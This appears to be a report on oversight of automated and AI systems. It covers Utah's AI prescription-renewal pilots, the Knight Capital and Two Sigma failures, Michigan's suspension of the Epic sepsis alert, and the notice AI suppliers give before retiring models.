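About three months after Doctronic's launch, Utah published an update on its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. The pilot was still in its first stage, and neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and the clinicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to patients as minor to moderate at most. A clinician had to authorise every renewal, so the absence of reported incidents reflects the combined performance of the AI and its reviewers. The disagreements are better evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

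Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most measurements of them until later stages.

Doctronic's earlier evidence comes from urgent care rather than prescription renewals. Its proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by the company's chief executive, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Someone renewing a blood pressure drug may have no symptoms, unlike an urgent-care patient with a new complaint to describe.

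Nolla's pilot is two months old, and neither the company nor the state appears to have published results from it.

### Objections from doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April to object to the Doctronic pilot, which it had learned about only after the parties made the agreement. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Holland & Knight report that the board warned of refills without adequate clinical oversight and that the state declined to suspend the pilot. The state did remove two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay.

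Nolla met the board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews of the company's prescriptions. This gives the reviews some independence from Nolla, which has a commercial reason to want high agreement rates.

The American Medical Association objects to both the principle and the procedure. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI tools can help doctors but should not practise medicine on their own, and that he did not think they could meet the standards expected of humans. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) criticised the staged design because it makes human review "episodic rather than continuous".

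A high agreement rate in continuous review, though, may partly reflect physicians accepting whatever the AI proposes. The rate is more informative if physicians record their own choice of treatment before seeing the AI's proposal.

### The case for wider access

Supporters compare the AI with the care patients can actually get. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, said in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) that he expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035.

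For acne, Nolla reports an average wait of 61 days to see a dermatologist in Utah and says 11 counties have none. It estimates that 100,000 Utahns have active acne and that only about 10% ever see a dermatologist. The app costs about $5 a month, plus around $50 a month for custom-mixed medicines, while a dermatologist visit typically costs $150 to $300. Fadul also argues that dermatologists who see fewer routine acne cases have more time for melanoma.

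The argument is stronger for renewals, because a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke, while one who waits two months for an acne cream is uncomfortable. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Not all of those patients stopped because they couldn't get a renewal, so the figure doesn't measure how many lives faster renewals would save.

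Doctronic's mistakes could also do more damage. Its list includes blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeat, whereas the most likely side effects of Nolla's creams and gels are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla's small early stages are therefore easier to defend than Doctronic's, even though they cover fewer patients. The state could reasonably ask for a much longer record for a blood thinner than for a vitamin supplement, but the agreement applies the same stages to both.

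### A draft law on what counts as review

On 24 November 2026, Utah's AI office posted draft language for a bill on clinical AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the bill's definition of "meaningful review", which requires a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. The definition excludes checking only a sample, checking afterwards, letting an output proceed unless a clinician stops it, and giving the clinician too little time. The draft is more specific than the laws that require a clinician to decide on insurance denials.

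By this definition, only Nolla's first 100 patients get meaningful review. The draft would allow a system to prescribe without meaningful review, as Nolla would in its later stages, only under a mitigation agreement, which could not waive malpractice liability. Patients could sue whoever controls such a system, including its developer, as they would a health care provider, and could recover the full amount from any one of those responsible. A company that passed every stage would still need a temporary agreement to keep prescribing without meaningful review.

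## Two trading firms: old code left in place and warnings left unresolved

In Utah, a system gets more authority once it has built up a good record. Two American trading firms, Knight Capital and Two Sigma, ran software for years with weaknesses that did not show in its record. Knight employees received 97 emails about the fault on the morning it occurred. The weakness at Two Sigma was known to employees more than four years before the firm dealt with it.

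Knight's program followed fixed rules to send customers' orders to stock exchanges, and Two Sigma used statistical models to forecast prices. Neither case involved modern AI, but the cases still matter for AI because the firms failed at tasks that any software can require: removing a function they no longer used, making someone responsible for a warning, and acting on it. Knight's program also acted without a person's approval, as many AI agents do.

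The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated both firms. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court has tested them.

### A rule written for runaway orders

By 2010, an algorithm could send more than 1,000 orders a second to an exchange. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC worked out what could happen if such an algorithm malfunctioned and nobody noticed for two minutes. If the average order was for 300 shares at $20 each, the total would be

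1,000 orders × 120 seconds × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million

The SEC therefore adopted the market access rule for brokers and dealers that trade directly on exchanges or similar venues. Under *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a firm must design its controls to reject any order that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders. The firm must review the controls at least once a year and address any problems promptly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

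These controls have to work before an order reaches the market. An employee watching a screen sees only trades that have already happened, and thousands more may follow while she works out what is wrong.

The rule is binding, unlike the American guidance on models. Brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011, about a year before Knight's accident.

### How Knight revived a function it had retired

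Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, according to the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). One of its main systems was a router called SMARS, which split customers' orders, where necessary, into smaller ones for different exchanges. An order for 1,000 shares might become ten orders for 100 each.

The router had once included a function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares that Power Peg had traded and stopped it when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where an incoming order could still start it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. Nobody tested Power Peg afterwards. It could still send orders, but it would no longer stop when the customer's order was complete.

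This did no harm for seven years. Then the New York Stock Exchange planned to launch a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code to take part. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, but it reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had formerly switched Power Peg on. A "yes" would send an order to the new programme on servers with the new code, but would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

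Knight began installing the new code on its eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time, and a technician missed one. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, but there were none for this router, and no second technician checked the work.

The old code was harmless until Knight's programmers reused its flag. Canada's guideline lets an institution keep a retired model as a fallback, but Knight had left its old function connected to the market. The programmers were relying on a colleague to delete that function later, and to do so correctly eight times.

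### Ninety-seven emails without an owner

On the morning of 1 August, Knight received orders for the new programme that customers wanted executed before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., these orders caused one of Knight's internal systems to send automatic emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of these emails to a group of employees before the market opened at 9:30.

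The emails named the faulty system and a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier, and they arrived within days of a change to that system. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them when they came in. Knight had not made any particular person responsible for reading them, judging how serious they were and responding by a certain time.

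An owner would have had 89 minutes to decide to keep the router disconnected at 9:30 and join the exchange's new programme a day late. This would have caused fairly little disruption, though some customers' other orders would have had to go through another system or wait. The owner would also have needed the authority to decide alone, since a technician can easily spend an hour and a half finding an executive to approve the decision.

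Such warnings are easier to recognize afterwards. Trading systems produce many automatic messages, and an employee who had to investigate all of them would soon stop reading carefully. A narrower rule would have been enough here. For example, for a week after any change to the router, Knight could have sent every repeated error message that named the router to the manager who had approved the change.

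### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to exchanges after it had filled the customers' orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that those orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

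In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

#### What the people watching could see

Senior staff noticed a problem as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring screen showed a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. The screen did not display the limit, so staff had to know it. When trading was heavy, the screen fell behind and its figures became inaccurate. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each one had come from.

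Knight therefore had a human on the loop who saw the problem almost at once. But its staff had no instructions about when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The firm relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

#### The fix that made it worse

In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code, the flag started Power Peg on those servers too.

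Restoring the previous version is a normal response to a bad update, but it is safe only if that version can still handle the data it will receive. At Knight, the meaning of the flag had changed, so the team would also have had to remove the flag from incoming orders. They could hardly have known this before they found the cause. If they had disconnected the router first, a wrong guess about the cause would have delayed the repair without causing more unwanted trades.

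### Which control would have stopped Knight's losses

Knight had received a smaller warning ten months earlier. After a weekend test in October 2011, one trading desk mistakenly kept using the test data to quote prices on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, changed one of its controls and added an item to a checklist. It did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

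Knight's review of the market access rule was similarly narrow. Compliance staff and their colleagues listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said in the SEC (2013) press release that brokers have to ask what would happen if any component of any of their systems malfunctioned.

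The SEC identified several missing controls, any of which might have prevented or limited the accident. These controls differ in how many other problems they would catch.

| Control | Effect on this accident | Effect on other faults in the router |
|---|---|---|
| Delete Power Peg in 2003 | Prevents it | None |
| Retest Power Peg in 2005 | Probably prevents it, if Knight then repairs or deletes the function | None |
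| Have a second technician check the installation | Probably prevents it | Catches other installation mistakes |
| Give the error emails an owner | Probably prevents it, if the owner can keep the router disconnected | Catches faults that produce an error message |
| Compare orders leaving the router with orders entering it, and stop the router automatically | Limits the loss | Limits any fault that sends too many orders |

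The second technician would have been the cheapest control, but the automatic stop would have stopped the failure most reliably, because it did not require anyone to foresee this particular fault. Knight's staff did not need to know about Power Peg to realise that a router should not keep buying shares for a customer whose order is complete.

A limit on the account would have had a similar effect. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit of $2 million would have stopped the router almost immediately, but it might also have stopped it on ordinary days. A $200 million limit would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds, with a loss of about $14 million if losses grew in line with positions. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

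Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. This was the SEC's first case under the market access rule. The rule does not mention retired software, but the SEC found that Knight had violated the rule's general requirement for reasonable controls, partly by failing to prevent old code from starting up on servers connected to the market. A binding rule about risk can therefore cover poorly retired software, even if its drafters had mainly live systems in mind.

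### Two Sigma: a known weakness left open

Two Sigma manages money for pension funds and other large investors. Its researchers build models that forecast the prices of shares and other investments, and the firm uses the forecasts to decide what to buy and sell. A model's forecasts depend partly on its parameters, the numbers that determine how it uses data.

Two Sigma kept the parameters of some models in a database. Employees warned that many of their colleagues had unrestricted access to it, according to Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says*. Someone could change the parameters after a model had been approved and put into use, and the firm would then be trading on a different model from the one it had approved.

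The SEC (2025) says in its settlement announcement that Two Sigma employees had recognised weaknesses in some models by March 2019, but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. The SEC also found that the firm had not adopted written policies and procedures to deal with the weaknesses, and had failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models.

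#### What the employee allegedly changed

That employee was Jian Wu, a researcher. The SEC sued him in September 2025 (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). It alleges that from November 2021 he secretly changed at least 14 models he had built or helped to build, making them largely copy the forecasts of Two Sigma's other models. It also alleges that he told the firm these models produced original forecasts.

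Copying matters because firms use several models to get independent forecasts. For example, a firm might put $10 million into a stock for each model that predicts it will rise. If two models predict a rise, the firm invests $20 million, but if one is a copy of the other, the firm has doubled its bet without any additional evidence. The SEC alleges that Wu's changes made Two Sigma trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended.

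Monitoring each model's accuracy might not have exposed this, because a copy of a good model forecasts about as well as the original. To detect it, Two Sigma would have had to compare the models' forecasts with one another, or check that the parameters in use were still the ones it had approved.

According to the SEC, the changes cost certain clients at least $165 million. Other clients may have gained, since a doubled bet also earns twice as much when the forecast is right, but few people investigate an unexpected profit. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and paid $90 million in penalties, split equally between its two advisory companies.

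Federal prosecutors announced fraud and money laundering charges against Wu in September 2025, when he was a fugitive. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that his changes inflated his pay for one year to about $23 million. When the firm found out, he allegedly made further changes to hide the earlier ones.

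These are allegations. In a December 2023 court filing, Wu denied responsibility for the losses and blamed them on Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions, Mint reports. He also said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. If so, the open database was part of how the firm normally worked, and one unauthorised change would have been hard to tell from the others.

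### Why nothing followed the warnings

One possible reason for the delay is that the two people in charge could not agree. John Overdeck and David Siegel founded Two Sigma in 2001 and, in 2023, were the only members of its management committee. In a filing that March, the firm listed their disagreements as a material risk to clients, as Parmar (2023) reported in *Cofounders of a $60 billion hedge fund disagree about nearly everything*. The firm said the tensions were already making it harder for employees to do important research and engineering work. Business Insider India quotes the firm as saying in the filing that the committee also could not agree on the authority of several senior officers or on matters of "corporate governance and oversight".

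The way the founders divided the firm may have made this weakness harder to fix. Overdeck led the researchers who designed the models, while Siegel led the engineers who built the systems that ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *A Hedge-Fund Billionaire’s Two Bitter Wars*. Under the original operating agreement, the founders had to agree on most decisions. Restricting researchers' access to a database would presumably have affected both groups, so perhaps neither founder could have decided it alone. Wu also blamed the feud for the weak controls, though he had an obvious interest in doing so.

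The feud is unlikely to explain the whole delay. The founders' relationship deteriorated further during the pandemic, but staff had already identified the weaknesses about a year before it began. The founders were still running the firm and still at odds when Two Sigma dealt with the weaknesses in August 2023, so they were evidently able to agree once the problem had become urgent.

A more ordinary explanation is that the weakness seemed harmless. Locking the database would have slowed researchers every day, while leaving it open would do visible damage only if someone misused it. Wu's alleged changes began in November 2021, at least 32 months after staff recognised the weaknesses. A manager who kept putting off the repair during those months would have seen no bad result and might well have concluded that it could wait.

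Two Sigma required some departing employees to state in their separation agreements that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. The SEC found that this broke its rule protecting whistleblowers. It treated the requirement as a separate violation and did not blame it for the four-year delay. Still, employees whose managers have ignored a warning have few other places to take it, and such an agreement makes going to the regulator riskier.

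### A warning that somebody has to act on

Knight's staff had the information about the fault, but no one was assigned to read it. Two Sigma's staff had understood and reported the weakness, so better alerts would have helped little, but no one at the firm was required to act on their reports. U.S. Bank had the same problem with written warnings about its caps on alerts.

At Two Sigma, restricting who could change a live model and requiring a second person to approve each change would have broken the chain of events. Wu would then have needed a colleague's agreement, or an accomplice, to alter a model after its release. Prosecutors also allege that he tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, which these controls would not have addressed. An independent validator using different data would have had a better chance of catching that.

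But employees had warned about the missing restriction, and the firm also needed a procedure that would force somebody to introduce it. The market access rule obliges brokers to address problems promptly, but it does not cover investment advisers, so the SEC relied instead on Two Sigma's general duty to its clients and on a rule about compliance programmes. Sanjay Wadhwa, then the SEC's acting head of enforcement, said that advisers must deal with serious weaknesses "promptly and fully", which leaves each firm to decide how many days it has to act.

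A firm can set a deadline for fixing a problem and decide in advance what happens if the person responsible misses it. At a firm like Two Sigma, that person might have 90 days to restrict the database. On the 91st day, access would close for everyone except two administrators, unless a named senior manager signed a statement accepting the risk for another 90 days. If access closed, researchers who could no longer adjust their models would press for a proper solution. To keep the database open from June 2019 to November 2021, the manager would have had to sign about ten times. An auditor or regulator could then see from the signatures who had decided to wait.

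If every report can lead to an automatic shutdown, employees may hesitate to report a weakness in a system their colleagues depend on, and managers may press them to describe it as minor. The automatic response should therefore restrict no more of the system than the weakness requires. For example, closing a database to edits leaves the approved models running, so clients' money stays invested as intended. Cutting off a payment system or a tool that doctors use could do more harm than the weakness itself, so in those cases it may be safer to send the overdue warning straight to the board.

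## A hospital switches off its sepsis alert

Two Sigma took more than four years to deal with a weakness its staff had reported, but in the spring of 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a troublesome sepsis alert less than four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient.

The alert came from the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and clinicians try to treat it within hours. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, using the patient's record. Epic suggested setting the alert threshold between five and eight, and a hospital committee at Michigan chose six.

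### Who noticed and who decided

Nurses reported that alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable", the researcher Karandeep Singh recalled in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Singh chaired the hospital's committee for clinical AI, which had the authority to stop the alerts and did so in April. By contrast, nobody in the group that received Knight Capital's 97 emails was required to read them.

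*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter that Singh co-wrote, describes the decision but not what clinicians used instead. Presumably they relied on vital signs, laboratory tests and their own judgement, as they largely had before. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examines Michigan's records from 2018 to 2020. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

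The committee in effect suspended the model, although the letter says the model was decommissioned. The hospital kept calculating scores until at least December 2020. In November 2021 Singh spoke of the alert threshold in the present tense, and the original model was still triggering Michigan's alerts when the hospital replaced it in late 2024. The published accounts don't say when the alerts came back or mention any test the model had to pass first.

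### How drift makes a model fail

A model can lose accuracy as conditions move away from those it learned from. This loss, called drift, is often slow, but the pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks.

Suppose 100 patients in a hospital have a fever and 20 of them have bacterial sepsis. A model trained on such patients links a fever to a 20% chance of sepsis. Then 100 Covid patients arrive with fevers, and only two of them have bacterial sepsis. The chance for a feverish patient is now 22 in 200, or 11%, but a fever still raises the model's risk score as much as before.

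Finlayson and colleagues blame this kind of change for the spurious alerts at Michigan. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, were more cautious, although Singh co-authored that study too. They counted the alerts the model would generate in four health systems, including Michigan's, at a threshold of six.

| Week beginning | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
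|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first Covid patient | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first Covid patient | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which removed healthier patients from the count, and not from drift. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to about 14% by the third week after the first Covid patient. The rest of the rise came from additional alerts. Some of those may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker, but the researchers did not measure accuracy. They point out that even correct alerts can disrupt a hospital that lacks the staff to respond, and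 that the usual response to an alert was designed for bacterial sepsis.

Models can also drift when a hospital changes how it codes diagnoses. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) describes an experiment with a different sepsis model at BIDMC, a Boston medical centre. The model's accuracy fell sharply by the end of 2015, partly because the hospital had adopted a new version of the international diagnosis codes. It had also acquired several other hospitals. The model began to flag patients who never developed sepsis and to miss some who became seriously ill.

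Payment rules can have a similar effect. When Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, according to a study cited in Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*. Most of the increase presumably came from the new codes and payments rather than from more severe infections. A model trained on the old records would have learned a different meaning of "sepsis" from the one hospitals now used.

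### The model was weak before the pandemic

The Epic model was probably never sound at Michigan, so drift alone is unlikely to explain its failure. In June 2021, researchers at the university published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, before anyone there had Covid.

The Michigan test measured how well Epic's model separated patients with sepsis from other patients by calculating its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, but its AUC was 0.63 in the Michigan test, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

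Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%. It alerted on 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. For a group of wards that treats 1,000 patients, the same rates give these counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff would have to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. That ratio overstates the alert's benefit, because staff were already treating most of the 22. Only about five had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have to check 38 patients for each one the alert might have helped. If each check took ten minutes, that would be more than six hours of checks for each of those five.

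Kamran and colleagues showed why the alerts added so little. When they counted every score up to a patient's discharge, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores recorded before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and to 0.47 when they also excluded those recorded after the first sign of treatment. The model used treatments such as antibiotics as inputs, so a doctor who prescribed them for suspected sepsis could raise the score and set off an alert for a condition she already suspected.

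An Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations had studied the model with different workflows and published evidence that it benefited patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Such benefits are possible, since an alert can prompt staff on a busy ward to act even if a doctor elsewhere already suspects sepsis. But they wouldn't make the model's predictions at Michigan more accurate.

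The nurses' reports therefore led to the right action but covered only part of the problem. Nurses notice when alerts sound too often, but they can't easily notice the 44 patients for whom no alert sounds, because a missed case looks like any other patient until someone diagnoses it. A hospital that waits for complaints will tend to catch models that alert too often and keep using those that miss cases.

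### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. It had developed the first, a regression with fixed weights, on pooled data from three health organisations. The second combines many decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Epic explained in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that it had also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that did not exist when it built the first version.

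Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four health systems, again including Michigan's. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. When the researchers excluded scores from after clinicians had begun to act, the updated model's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so Epic seems to have largely fixed the most serious fault.

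The new model still raises many false alarms. With the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Michigan had the lowest figure. About 190 of every 1,000 patients there would trigger an alert, roughly as many as with the old model. The old model caught only a third of cases, though the two tests used different patients and definitions.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The new version cannot give a reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

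The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied its threshold from another could miss many more cases or get far more alerts than it expected.

The switch between versions is also one of the few well-documented replacements of a hospital model. The four health systems changed which model triggered the alerts and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They left the old model running silently, which made the comparison possible. This is close to the benchmark that Canada's guideline recommends for banks.

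Epic reported that in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations still used the original model, while 95 used the new one. The original's results varied widely between hospitals, so some of these organisations may have tested it and found that it works for their patients, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

### Who checks a hospital's models, and who can withdraw one

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI connected to their health records, according to a survey reported by ONC, the federal office for health information technology. Of those hospitals, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. After launch, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models, but only 58% did so for all or most of them.

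*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review from October 2026, gives 58.1% as the share of hospitals that monitored their models at all, but this appears to be the share that monitored all or most of their models. It may be more worrying that 18% of the hospitals in the survey did not know whether they monitored their models, although the person answering was typically the chief information officer. About half of the hospitals invited did not respond, and their practice could be worse.

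Two thirds of hospitals in the survey named a special committee or task force as accountable for evaluating models, and 74% named more than one person or group. Involving several groups can help if each brings different knowledge, but accountability for evaluation does not establish who may switch a model off. A nurse who reports a problem during a night shift needs to know which group can act on it that night.

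The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance in September 2025. They want hospitals to name who monitors AI locally and to test it regularly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. The Joint Commission now also certifies hospitals that show suitable governance and monitoring. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that this certification is voluntary and does not cover the AI products themselves.

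Pathology and radiology have gone further towards criteria for withdrawing AI tools. *High Time for Pathology AI*, an article for laboratories that examine tissue samples, recommends that departments set warning and stop thresholds in advance. Crossing one can lead to an investigation, a supervised update or, if patients are at risk, a temporary suspension. After a significant change, the department may have to validate the tool again before reactivating it, and should have a plan for restoring the previous version. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* also calls for "stop rules" and a named owner, because many institutions use AI without a lasting way to monitor it.

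A stop rule for the sepsis alert could have been simple. In the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks before the first Covid case. A rule requiring a meeting when the weekly figure passed 12% would have triggered one by the third week of the pandemic, around a week before Michigan's committee acted. To their credit, the nurses were nearly as fast as this rule would have been, but a hospital can't count on its staff to be that quick.

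The rule would not have detected the model's older weakness, since an alert rate of 9% looks normal. A hospital can find that weakness only by comparing the model's scores with later diagnoses, including those of patients who never had an alert.

STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that other hospitals also turned off Epic's alerts because there were so many. Michigan's is still the best-documented case. Detailed accounts of such decisions are rare, so it is harder for a hospital to learn what happened to patients after another hospital switched off the same model.

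### Keeping a bad alert or removing it

The case for keeping even a mediocre alert is that sepsis kills quickly. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combines 18 studies that measured deaths and finds that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. If 15 in 100 patients would otherwise die, that would mean about three fewer deaths per 100. But the finding is an association and comes from emergency departments, so it can't show that Epic's first model saved anyone on Michigan's wards.

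The earlier test gives a better idea of what Michigan stood to lose. In ten and a half months, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. At that rate, alerts could have helped at most about 17 patients a month, and probably fewer, because staff do not act on every alert. The model also wrongly flagged about 580 stays a month. During the first wave of Covid, every false alarm took a nurse away from patients who were sicker than usual.

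On those figures, the committee was right to stop the alerts. The case for stopping them would be weaker with the new version, which finds more cases, and at a hospital whose staff have come to depend on the alerts. The four health systems in the 2026 test could not run both versions silently before choosing one, because their clinicians depended on the alerts for patient care.

A hospital in that position can reduce the number of alerts reaching the ward without switching them off. It can raise the threshold, although it will then miss more cases, or silence repeat alerts for the same patient for eight hours. It can also have a small team screen the alerts before contacting the ward. If it does switch them off, it can keep calculating the scores to check what the alerts would have caught, and restore them if they would have been useful.

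The hospital also has to tell every nurse and doctor on the day the alerts stop, because someone who still expects a warning may take the silence to mean the patient is safe.

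## When the AI company withdraws the model

The University of Michigan's hospital chose when to stop its sepsis alerts and when to replace the model behind them. A bank that rents a language model over the internet may not have that choice, because the model runs on the supplier's computers. Once the supplier retires it, every process that relied on it has to change or stop, even if the model was still working well.

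AI companies often withdraw models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires old models to free capacity for new ones. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and had withdrawn it by the end of November 2026.

### How much notice suppliers give

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In the first half of 2025 it gave about six months' notice for some models, but every notice period since December 2025 has been 60 to 62 days. The current period, for Claude Opus 4.5, runs from 23 November to 22 January, so a bank's testers will lose part of it to the Christmas holidays.

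OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Previews may get only two weeks, and OpenAI advises against using them for critical work unless the customer can switch quickly. It can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. GPT-5 and o3 will shut down on 11 December 2026, exactly six months after the notice. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are getting only three months, until 14 January 2027, and OpenAI's schedule gives no reason for the shorter period. One poster on OpenAI's developer forum complained in a post title that this shutdown comes "without required notice".

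As of June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* promised "advance notice" but no minimum period. In practice, the notice has varied widely. Google gave more than three months' notice before shutting down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June. On 18 September, it told users of its developer service that it had not deprecated the Gemini 2.5 models and would keep serving them until further notice. On 2 November, it announced that it would shut down Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

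Institutions that rent a model through a cloud company also have to check that company's withdrawal dates. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, resells many companies' models through its Bedrock service. For models launched there since 7 September 2026, AWS gives either six months' or 45 days' notice, depending on the model, according to its *Model lifecycle*. A customer who leaves a model idle for 15 days during the notice period may lose access early. This could happen to a bank that keeps the old model only as a fallback, or runs it only at the end of each month. Sending the model a test request every week should prevent this.

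### Pinned versions and silent changes

An application specifies a model by name in every request. A pinned name refers to one fixed version, while a floating name such as "gemini-flash-latest" refers to whichever version the supplier currently assigns to it. Google changed the model behind that name on 21 January 2026 and again on 19 May. A bank using the name would have switched to a model it had not validated, even though no one there had changed anything.

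Requests that use a pinned model name normally fail once the model is retired. This happens with Anthropic's retired models, and AWS does not move customers to a new model automatically. Google's developer service, however, may send requests for a pinned model to a different one. On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after releasing it, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's separate platform for businesses still supported the older model in mid-November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, so a bank that used it there had more time to switch.

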